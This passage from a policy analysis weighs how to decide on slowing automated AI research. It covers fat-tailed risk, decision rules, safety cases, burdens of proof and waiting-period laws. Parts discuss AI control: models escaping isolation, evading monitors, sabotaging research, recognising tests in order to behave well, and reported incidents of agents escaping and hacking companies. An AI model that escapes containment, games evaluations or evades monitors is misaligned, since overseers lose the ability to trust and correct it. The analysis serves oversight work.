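So far the worst outcome has had a definite score, such as 0 or −200. The economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome is.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 10 units, a 0.1% chance of losing 100, a 0.01% chance of losing 1,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. This is a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probabilities of extreme losses shrink too slowly to offset the losses' growing size. If each loss were a hundredth as likely as the one before it, the total would settle at about 0.11, and the extreme cases would add little to it.

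Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that uncertainty about how a system works can produce fat tails, which can remain even after people have learned from the available evidence. Without a limit on the possible damage, the expected loss can become indefinitely large, a result economists call the dismal theorem. An expected-value calculation would then justify almost any expense to reduce the risk slightly.

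William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important, but concluded that the theorem holds only if the tail of the distribution and people's aversion to extreme losses both take particular forms, conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) again describes those conditions as limited.

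For AI, Nordhaus's reply works if a government counts only people alive now, because a catastrophe could kill at most all of them. The loss is enormous but finite, so the break-even formula still gives an answer. The reply is weaker for someone who counts every possible future generation, since there is no obvious place to stop counting. That person needs to choose a limit and defend it.

A milder version of Weitzman's problem affects anyone who averages experts' estimates. Suppose that, of ten equally credible experts, nine put *p* at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1% and the average is about 2.1%. If a delay removes 10% of the risk, an official who uses the average should value the delay about twenty times as highly as one who uses the median. The average is the right number for an expected-value calculation, but here one expert's estimate accounts for almost all of it. Before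 relying on the average, the official should find out why that expert disagrees with the other nine.

### Choosing without probabilities

If the parties can't agree on probabilities at all, they can use a rule that doesn't need them. Under maximin, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, though Gardiner would use this rule only under certain conditions. Under minimax regret, they work out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

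Suppose faster AI research is either dangerous or benign. If it is dangerous, continuing scores −100 and slowing scores −40. If it is benign, continuing scores 10 and slowing scores 6. Maximin favours slowing, because its worst outcome is −40 and the worst outcome of continuing is −100. Minimax regret also favours slowing, because a government that continues could end up 60 points worse off than if it had slowed, while one that slows could end up only 4 points worse off than if it had continued.

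Expected value favors slowing unless danger is unlikely. If *q* is the chance that faster research is dangerous, continuing is worth 10 − 110*q* on average and slowing is worth 6 − 46*q*, so continuing is better only if *q* is below 6.25%. Two officials who put the chance of danger at 10% and 60% should both slow down, and they don't need to resolve their disagreement to decide.

Then someone points out a third possibility, that a reckless rival takes the lead. Continuing scores −20 in that case, and slowing scores −90. The regrets are in brackets:

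| | Dangerous | Benign | Reckless rival takes the lead | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −100 (60) | 10 (0) | −20 (0) | −100 | 60 |
| Slow | −40 (0) | 6 (4) | −90 (70) | −90 | 70 |

Minimax regret now favours continuing, because the largest regret is 60 for continuing and 70 for slowing. Maximin still favours slowing, but by only 10 points. The minimax regret result changed because the list of states changed, without any new evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Whoever writes the list can therefore have more influence on the decision than the experts who argue about the probabilities.

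The scores affect the result just as much. If slowing scored −79 in the third state instead of −90, its largest regret would be 59 and minimax regret would favour slowing again. No one can measure the consequences of a lost lead accurately enough to tell −79 from −90.

Bringing probabilities back in helps a little. With three states, continuing has the higher expected value if 64 times the chance of danger is less than 4 plus 66 times the chance that the reckless rival takes the lead. If the chance of danger is 20%, continuing is better only if the chance of the rival taking the lead is above about 13%. Officials can at least discuss whether a chance that high is plausible.

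The result also depends on which options are considered. Suppose the government could slow down but speed up again if a rival doesn't also slow. This option might score −45, 5 and −25 in the three states, because inspections and changes of plan have some drawbacks. Its worst score is −45 and its largest regret is 5, so it beats both other options under both rules. But those scores assume that the government would notice a rival's progress in time, which is far from certain when companies keep their best models private.

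Robust decision making is a way to look for options like this. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that plans based on a single forecast tend to fail because the parties either can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it too much and have no plan in case it is wrong. Analysts using robust decision making instead test each policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. They can then improve the policy before anyone agrees on how likely each future is. They still have to choose which futures to test, so the problem of the third column remains, but a list of hundreds is less likely to leave out something obvious than a list of two.

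### How these calculations go wrong

The most common mistake is false precision. Bostrom calculates a best delay of eight months for a 20% risk by assuming that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Under the same method, the best choice would be to launch at once if it removed 5%, and to wait about three years if it removed 20%. Nobody knows the true rate to within a factor of two. The calculation can also contain errors. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's work to allow for pauses, and reported in August 2025 that a mistake in the code had hidden some cases in which a pause was worthwhile. It is safer to report the point at which the decision changes, such as the 6.25% above, than a single best answer.

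Leaving out states is harder to fix, because no one can list every way that AI might go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a deeper problem than unknown probabilities, because an outcome has to be identified before anyone can give it a probability. They also ask how anyone would estimate the damages in Acemoglu and Lensman's model in advance. They suggest adapting a method from terrorism insurance, in which the US government gives insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened and asks what it would cost them. For AI, one team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their likelihood and cost, so that the people who invent a frightening story don't also decide how probable it is.

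The same effort should go into the ways a slowdown could fail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many of them. For example, an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes with less oversight. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends.

Analysts can count benefits twice without noticing. A new cancer drug saves lives and also adds to national output, so someone who values the lives at $10 million each and then adds the whole increase in output counts part of the drug's value twice. A similar mistake is to treat the full value of a cure as the loss from a one-year delay, when patients lose only one year of its benefits. Supporters of a slowdown can also overcount, for example by adding up the effects of safeguards that overlap. If monitoring and a slower pace would each remove 30% of the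 risk by catching the same failures, together they would remove 30%, not 60%.

Finally, each further delay needs its own calculation, though people often treat one delay as if it settled all later ones. Suppose *p* is 5%, and each year of delay removes 10% of the remaining risk and reduces future value by 0.5%. The first year is worth it, because the break-even loss is 0.52%. By the second year *p* has fallen to 4.5% and the break-even loss to 0.47%, so another year isn't worth it. In this case, the argument for the first year doesn't justify delaying forever, as an opponent might claim, or even renewing the delay, as a supporter might. An early delay can also use up a lead that would have been more valuable later.

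Bostrom deals with this problem by calculating a plan for when to launch instead of a fixed launch date. In one version of his model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the finished system is, but researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best plan is to launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones. In one scenario, the average wait under that plan was 1.4 years for a system that started with a 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that started with a 99% risk.

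## Setting what counts as proof of safety or of danger

Under Bostrom's plan, researchers launch a system after enough good test results. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a good result and how many are enough. Any law that makes developers prove safety or regulators prove danger requires similar decisions. If a legislature assigns the burden without setting a standard of proof, the law will probably become either an effective ban or a formality.

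### Impossible bans and empty forms

A rule has become a ban that can't be lifted when nobody can describe a result that would satisfy it. Under such a rule, officials respond to every submission by asking for more research without saying what is missing. Nobody has the authority to approve the work, and there is no deadline for a decision. Sometimes the only evidence officials would accept has to come from the forbidden work. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has some of these problems.

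A rule has become a formality when every applicant passes. Under such a rule, the applicant usually chooses the tests and the pass mark, and nothing happens if the evidence is weak. Undefined words like "adequate" and "appropriate" are another sign of an empty rule. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines severe harm quite precisely, in deaths and dollars, but commits the company only to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always argue that its safeguards do that.

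Drafters can easily check, before anyone applies, whether a rule would act as a ban or a formality. They can ask the regulator to describe an application that would only just pass, and a developer to describe one that would only just fail. The rule is probably a ban if the regulator can't do this, and probably a formality if the developer can't.

### How a safety case works

A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence, and a reviewer then tries to find flaws in it. For example, an AI company might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training. The argument might be that the training computers have no route to the outside and that software checks every change to the network settings. The evidence would include the settings, the record of changes, and a report from a team that spent a month trying to get a model out.

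The reviewer looks for ways the claim could still be false. Someone may have changed the settings after the team finished, the team may have used a weaker model than the one now in training, or the checking software might fail. These concerns are realistic, because the OpenAI model that got onto the internet in September did so through a configuration error. The company has to respond by fixing the system, adding evidence or making a narrower claim.

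During the pause that followed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

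Even in a mature industry, people can treat a safety case as a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. AI companies face a similar temptation to assume a new model is safe whenever the previous one caused no disaster.

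### A safety case for a model that does AI research

Suppose a developer wants to let a new model work on its successor. The claim might be that for the next six months the model can write code and run experiments, with a stated list of permissions, without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely once staff use them. A case for automated research would need those safeguards and several other steps:

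| What the developer has to show | Possible evidence | Is the evidence good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has only the access on the list | Permission settings and access logs | Yes, this is ordinary security work |
| Staff can stop the model quickly | Timed drills without warning | Mostly, unless the model resists |
| The model can't leave its isolated environment | Escape attempts by security experts and other models | Partly, because a stronger model might succeed where they failed |
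| Monitors would catch serious misbehavior | Planted examples, and a count of how many the monitors catch | Partly, because people can only plant what they think of |
| The model has no goals that would lead it to sabotage the work | Alignment tests | **No accepted evidence** |
| The model's research contains no hidden flaws | People recheck a sample of it | **No accepted evidence** for work that people can't fully check |
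| The research won't produce a far more capable system before the next review | Forecasts from past trends | **No accepted evidence** |

A developer that lacks evidence about a model's goals could argue instead that the model couldn't do much harm even if its goals were bad. Suppose the isolation would fail against 5% of serious escape attempts and the monitors would miss 10% of them. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.5% of attempts. But a model that can defeat the isolation may also be unusually good at evading the monitors. If the monitors miss every attempt that defeats the isolation, both safeguards fail in 5% of attempts.

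This argument doesn't help with hidden flaws, because the company wants to use the research outside the isolated environment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ajeya Cotra pointed out that the leading companies plan to rely more and more on AI for their safety work as well. Checking everything the AI produces slows the work down, but if people stop checking before they have good grounds for trust, they may be giving AI systems the power to take over.

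The gaps in the table do not by themselves require a company to stop using AI for research until it fills them all. A model that writes routine code under close review may need only the steps for which evidence exists. The gaps matter more as the model's work gets harder to check.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The first limit would depend on how well people can monitor a model. The companies could raise the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, which would have to wait at each limit until it showed that it had sufficient safeguards.

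OpenAI's proposal has no standard of proof yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal also doesn't settle where the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* distinguishes deciding that a model has reached a limit from deciding that people can monitor it well enough to continue. OpenAI has suggested a measure for the first decision but no test for the second.

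The measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It is pretraining loss on a different scale. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would still work if developers found ways to train better models on the same chips.

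thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but points out two problems. It leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and companies' scores are hard to compare because they split text into pieces differently and train on different data. On OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4 would have missed GPT-5.2, which was far more capable. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, added that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity could therefore be a reasonable signal that a model needs a closer look, but it can't show whether the model is safe.

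A test of monitoring could be much more direct. Outside reviewers might plant 200 harmful actions in a model's work and require the monitors to catch at least 190. If the monitors caught exactly 190, their true detection rate for such actions would probably be between 91% and 97%. Companies would still have to agree on how well hidden the planted actions should be, which matters more than whether the pass mark is 190 or 195.

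Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems harsh for something published the day before, but he will be right if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

### Duties that depend on missing methods

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would eventually require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Outside assessors would also report periodically on each company's progress toward recursive self-improvement, using methods that CAISI would develop later with the companies and others.

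The June blueprint would let a developer continue after a terrible result as long as it published the findings and its response, while the November proposal would require the developer to wait. In five months, OpenAI has greatly changed its position on whether developers may proceed by default, though this time it is asking for an agreement between companies. It has hardly changed the standard of proof.

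Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews OpenAI's blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group. Khan argues that the duties OpenAI presents as a list are really a sequence, because many of them depend on things nobody has built yet. Companies can't evaluate "severe risk" consistently until someone defines it, and they can't report progress toward recursive self-improvement until there is an agreed way to measure it. Definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition.

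The order matters because the blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Congress could override them in a day, while CAISI's methods might take years, leaving nothing working in place of SB 53 in the meantime. Khan also objects that the annual audits would check only whether a company follows its own framework, and that the company would choose what to redact. A regulator with a confidential, unredacted copy could at least check that nothing important was missing.

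Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That would give evaluations consequences, but it would not supply the missing evaluation methods, and bad tests do more harm when they can block a release.

### Whether it is too early to audit

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that much of the talk about auditing and verification is premature. An accountant can audit a company's books because there are rules about what the books must contain. AI companies make no standardized claims about the risk of losing control of their systems, and the claims they do make are too vague to confirm or disprove. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well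 on the tests. It is also impossible to put a confident upper limit on the risk over even a few months, because recursive self-improvement might suddenly produce much more capable systems.

Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, testing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents. Scientists with less to gain from speed could help set the standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Redactions limit how well readers can do this, as they did in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Outside groups have begun working inside OpenAI, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their reports may fill some of the gaps.

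*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests that a company follow a published policy on what it may redact, and that independent experts say publicly whether it has removed important evidence about risk. The preference for risk reports makes sense, because a company writing a safety case is arguing that its system is safe, whereas in a risk report it can conclude that the risk is high.

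Someone can accept most of Cotra's argument and still want requirements now, because people often develop methods in response to requirements. In 1962, Congress required "adequate and well-controlled" drug studies without defining the phrase, and the FDA didn't publish detailed criteria until 1970. If Congress had waited for the criteria, they might have taken much longer to appear. Similarly, an AI company has little reason to pay for a careful measurement of how often its monitors fail if nobody will ask for the result.

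This reply is strong for monitoring and isolation, where people already know roughly what to measure, but weaker for hidden goals. Drug companies could adopt controlled trials because these existed before 1962, but nobody has a reliable way to show that an AI system isn't concealing what it would do if it had the chance. A law that required such proof today would produce either a ban or paperwork that proves little. Methods may also arrive too late. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them.

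A legislature could therefore require the raw evidence for every step in the table immediately, but set pass marks only where a method exists. This would provide much of the evidence Cotra asks for in the essay. Officials would also have a reason to limit the model's role in research while the other steps remained unproven.

### Passing a test the model recognizes

Alignment tests are weaker evidence of safety if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave well only during the test. Claude Mythos apparently could tell in 29% of test transcripts.

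Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage research if it could get away with it. A test catches 95% of such models and never fails a harmless one. If the model passes, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 1%. Now suppose that most saboteurs would recognize the test and behave, so it catches only 30% of them. A pass should then lower the estimate only to about 15%.

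Failing a safety test is stronger evidence than passing one, because a model might behave well to look safe but has no obvious reason to look more dangerous than it is. Developers who want to prove safety should therefore rely less on good behavior in tests and more on safeguards that would work even if the model behaved badly. Records of the model's real work also help, although a model intent on sabotage could behave well until the stakes were high enough.

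### What would prove danger

People who want proof of danger before a slowdown should also describe what evidence would satisfy them. If they would accept only a catastrophe, no one could meet their standard in time to prevent it, just as no one could meet a demand for perfect safety.

An incident is the hardest evidence to dismiss because it has already happened. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites this summer's break-ins by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These break-ins prove that containment failed, but not that a similar failure with a stronger model would be catastrophic. Incident counts can also mislead, since a company that runs ten times as many agents may have more incidents even if each agent has become safer. And a government learns about incidents only if companies notice and report them.

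A speed-up in capabilities can be measured before any harm occurs, but it shows only that there is less time to respond. If safety work sped up by the same amount, a faster pace might be no more dangerous. Some measures of speed are also only indirect evidence of capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. But agents still needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

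Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring, rather than capability, to set the pace of AI progress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He has also said that companies may need to slow down when they can no longer confidently demonstrate that their systems are safe (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026)). On this view, the speed of research should be compared with progress in monitoring, so a doubling would be tolerable if monitoring kept up, but a much smaller increase could be too much if it didn't.

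A failed safety test is the most useful evidence of the three, provided that people agreed on the test beforehand, because it can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. Its implications also depend on whether the test measured what the model can do or how well the safeguards work. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards rather than a slowdown, which is a reasonable response to a dangerous capability if the safeguards work. If monitors then missed 40 out of 200 planted attacks, the case for stopping would be much stronger.

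If a model fails a safety test, the company can retrain it until it passes, so a later pass shouldn't by itself cancel the failure. The company should have to explain what went wrong and pass a new test that it hasn't trained the model for.

Several pieces of weak evidence can add up. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that continuing at the present pace is seriously dangerous. Then there is an incident, a speed-up and a failed test, each twice as likely if the danger is real. If the three are independent, the official's estimate should rise to 47%. But if the incident and the failed test are the same event, such as a system hacking an outside company during a test, that event should be counted once, and the estimate should rise only to 31%.

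The amount of proof needed depends on the response. One failed test of safeguards, or one serious incident that the company can't explain, should be enough to stop the affected work for a few weeks. A year's slowdown across the industry needs evidence that several companies have the same problem, that capabilities are improving faster than anyone can fix it, and that more time would help. The summer's incidents are good evidence of a shared problem. METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence that capabilities are improving faster than companies can fix the problem. The evidence that another year would help is the weakest, although OpenAI's pauses did lead to stricter isolation and better monitoring.

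### Risk limits from other industries

It would be simpler to set a numerical limit on risk, as regulators do in other fields. Aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. It also considers a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 intolerable for an accident that kills 50 or more people.

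Applied to the risk of human extinction from AI, the two British limits differ by a factor of 80 million. The limit for individuals would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction a year. The limit for large accidents works out at an average of one death per hundred years (50 deaths divided by 5,000 years). To keep the average that low when about 8 billion people could die, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be below 1 in 800 billion. The difference is this large because the regulator designed both limits for single workplaces, not for a risk to everyone at once.

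Nobody could show that an AI system met such limits. If a model completes a number of independent test tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below three divided by that number. A company would therefore need about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If it then gave its agents a million tasks a day, the result would still be consistent with up to 100 serious failures every day. Aircraft engineers can show a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour without flying for a billion hours because they combine the failure rates of parts they understand well, but a trained AI model has no such parts.

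*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists among the unsolved problems both how to set risk criteria and how to decide which risks to accept. Most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems, and the technology has changed too fast for scientists to reach a stable consensus.

A rule from British safety law applies better to AI. It requires employers to reduce risks until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A reviewer can apply this rule without knowing the chance of catastrophe. If a company uses 20% extra computing power for monitoring, and another 5% would halve the number of planted attacks that the monitors miss, the company should probably add it. But a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still be running an enormous risk.

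A government might want to publish a ceiling on acceptable risk, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year. A company whose own risk team estimated the chance at 5% would then have to explain why it was continuing. The ceiling would be useless as a pass mark, however, because no developer could prove that its risk was below it.

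## Writing a rule with a trigger, a time limit and a review

A law can require proof in stages, so that nobody has to prove that AI research automation is safe or dangerous in general. No developer could continue if it had to prove that its risk was below a ceiling, and regulators could never intervene if they had to prove that a catastrophe was likely. The law might first require companies to report how good their models are at AI research. When a new model passed a threshold, the company would have to keep it out of research for a fixed period and show in that time that particular safeguards worked. Officials would then clear the model or explain what was wrong.

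People who disagree about how much AI will speed up research may also find a conditional rule easier to accept than an immediate limit. Someone who expects a small speedup gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit that applies only if the speedup is large. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds could produce compromises for this reason.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, gives another reason to draft such a rule early. He expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has worked out how. He thinks that if a crisis comes and they have no good plan, they will shut down a company or two, or summon the chief executives and tell them "RSI [recursive self-improvement] is now banned".

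### The parts of a conditional rule

A simple version might work like this:

- *Trigger.* A company's new model scores at least 10% higher on a set of AI research tasks than the last model the agency cleared. The company has to run the tests and hand over the results.
- *Measure.* The company can't use the model to improve the capabilities of frontier models. It can still sell the model and use it for safety research.
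- *Time limit.* The wait lasts 60 days, and the agency can extend it once by another 60.
- *Evidence.* By day 45 the company submits its access logs, the results of shutdown drills and escape attempts, and the share of planted harmful actions that its monitors caught.
- *Decision.* The agency clears the model for six months of research, or states in writing which item is missing or inadequate. If the company has submitted everything and the agency says nothing by day 60, the research can start.

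The agency has to show only that the model passed the threshold, not that it is dangerous. The company then has to show that its safeguards work. If the agency wants a longer wait, it has to show that something specific is wrong. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, a company can release its model after 30 days regardless of what officials have found.

The trigger is the hardest part to write. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines two thresholds. A company crosses the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. It crosses the second when AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training.

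They call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and neither would work well in a law. To test for the first, a company would have to lay off half its engineers, which no company will do. A government that waited for the second would start too late, since by their estimate most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A test score is a cruder measure, but officials can check it.

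An incident could also be a trigger, but only if officials hear about it. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use internally.

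### IFP's definition of pacing

IFP's proposal to move resources out of the riskiest automated research is also conditional. Someone would first identify the kinds of research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that exceeded a threshold could use the freed computing power and staff to serve customers and build new applications, or to make further automation safer. The safety work would include defences outside the companies, such as those against cyberattacks and new viruses.

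IFP doesn't think automation justifies such a reallocation yet. It wants CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, to write the plan in advance and set the thresholds. These thresholds are likely to be contentious. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which compounds to about 11% a year.

Where the computing power for safety research comes from also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the risk to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage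 point. If that is right, a government could get most of the benefit without slowing research, though customers would lose services, which is close to the opposite of what IFP wants. The result depends on how much the extra computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured.

IFP gives five criteria for any policy that a government adopts now. The policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
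2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries; and
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

IFP's own recommendation that CAISI write guidelines for rapid improvement in AI capabilities does well on the first three. The guidelines would concern thresholds for unacceptable risk, would not delay any existing product, and would mostly take up officials' and experts' time. They also satisfy the fifth, because CAISI couldn't force anyone to follow them.

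The fourth criterion is a problem for the same reason. The guidelines disadvantage nobody until they are used, but a company that crossed a threshold and followed them voluntarily would fall behind competitors that ignored them. Making the guidelines binding would protect that company but create the kind of power that IFP warns about in its fifth criterion. IFP's criteria are therefore good for choosing preparations, but harder to satisfy once a government wants to slow anyone down.

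### Amodei's proposals

In his September essay, Amodei answers his own 2023 question about what people would do with extra time. He says companies would study and align current models, outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so, and the public would decide how society should use AI.

He proposed three steps. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two need partners.

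In November he turned the plan into five principles for a US law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable, but has to follow a defined process.
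3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

These principles go much further than the White House Accord, because they would let a government stop research inside a company. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

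The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Amodei points out that AI already helps with AI research in many mundane ways, so a law has to draw a line between those and a model that builds its successor without people. He suggests a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company can't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could make it much longer. A waiting period avoids having to decide which research projects count as self-improvement, although someone still has to decide which models are significantly more capable and which work counts as safety research.

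Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links this shorter period to pressure to keep up with competitors and reports that the company may lengthen it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment, and that it came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Anthropic therefore set the threshold, judged that it had crossed it and chose the response.

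### How much a waiting period slows research

Suppose a new generation of models takes 120 days to build. A wait of 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 12%, 60 days by 50% and 90 days by 75%, if all work stopped during the wait.

But the company can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do the work that would take 40 days with the new one, so they lose only 20 days.

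Exemptions reduce the delay further. If a quarter of the research also counts as safety work, researchers can use the new model for that part, so they lose 15 days of progress. If the company already tested each model for 20 days before giving it to researchers, the rule adds only 40 days of waiting, and the loss falls to 10 days.

| Time added to a 120-day cycle | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
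|---|---|---|---|
| All work stops | 14 days (12%) | 60 days (50%) | 90 days (75%) |
| Research continues with the previous model | 5 days (4%) | 20 days (17%) | 30 days (25%) |
| A quarter of it also counts as safety work | 3.5 days (3%) | 15 days (13%) | 22.5 days (19%) |
| The company already tested for 20 days | None | 10 days (8%) | 17.5 days (15%) |

The wait delays research more when the new model is a bigger improvement. If research continues on the old model and there are no exemptions, a 60-day wait sets research back about 5 days when the new model would make it 1.1 times as fast, and 40 days when the new model would make it 3 times as fast. This is useful in a speed limit because the wait has little effect on slow progress and a large effect on a feedback loop.

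The delays add up over several generations. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, which Amodei had called "very substantial", gains only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low.

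Both sets of estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, so neither independently confirms the other. It is still convincing that the numbers are small because a company that has to delay one stage of its work will continue with the others.

### The 60-day rule from start to finish

Suppose Congress considers applying the 60-day rule to American companies for three years. The rule sets a heavier burden of proof than SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to prove anything about safety. Its burden is lighter than drug law's because research can start if the company has submitted its evidence and the agency doesn't object.

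Whether the precautionary principle supports the rule depends on which version is used. The rule is meant to stop models from improving faster than people can check them, and the worst harm it might cause is letting a careless rival take the lead. Both harms have a credible mechanism and some evidence. But a rule that delays each generation of models by a few weeks is much less plausible as a cause of disaster than a national ban, so it has a better chance of passing Steel's consistency test. Gardiner's condition about gains still fails for anyone who expects AI to produce cures soon, so officials have to compare what would be lost with and without the rule.

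Experts' disagreement about speed matters less here than usual. If METR is wrong and AI has hardly accelerated research, the wait delays little. People who expect a large acceleration and consider it safe would lose the most from the wait.

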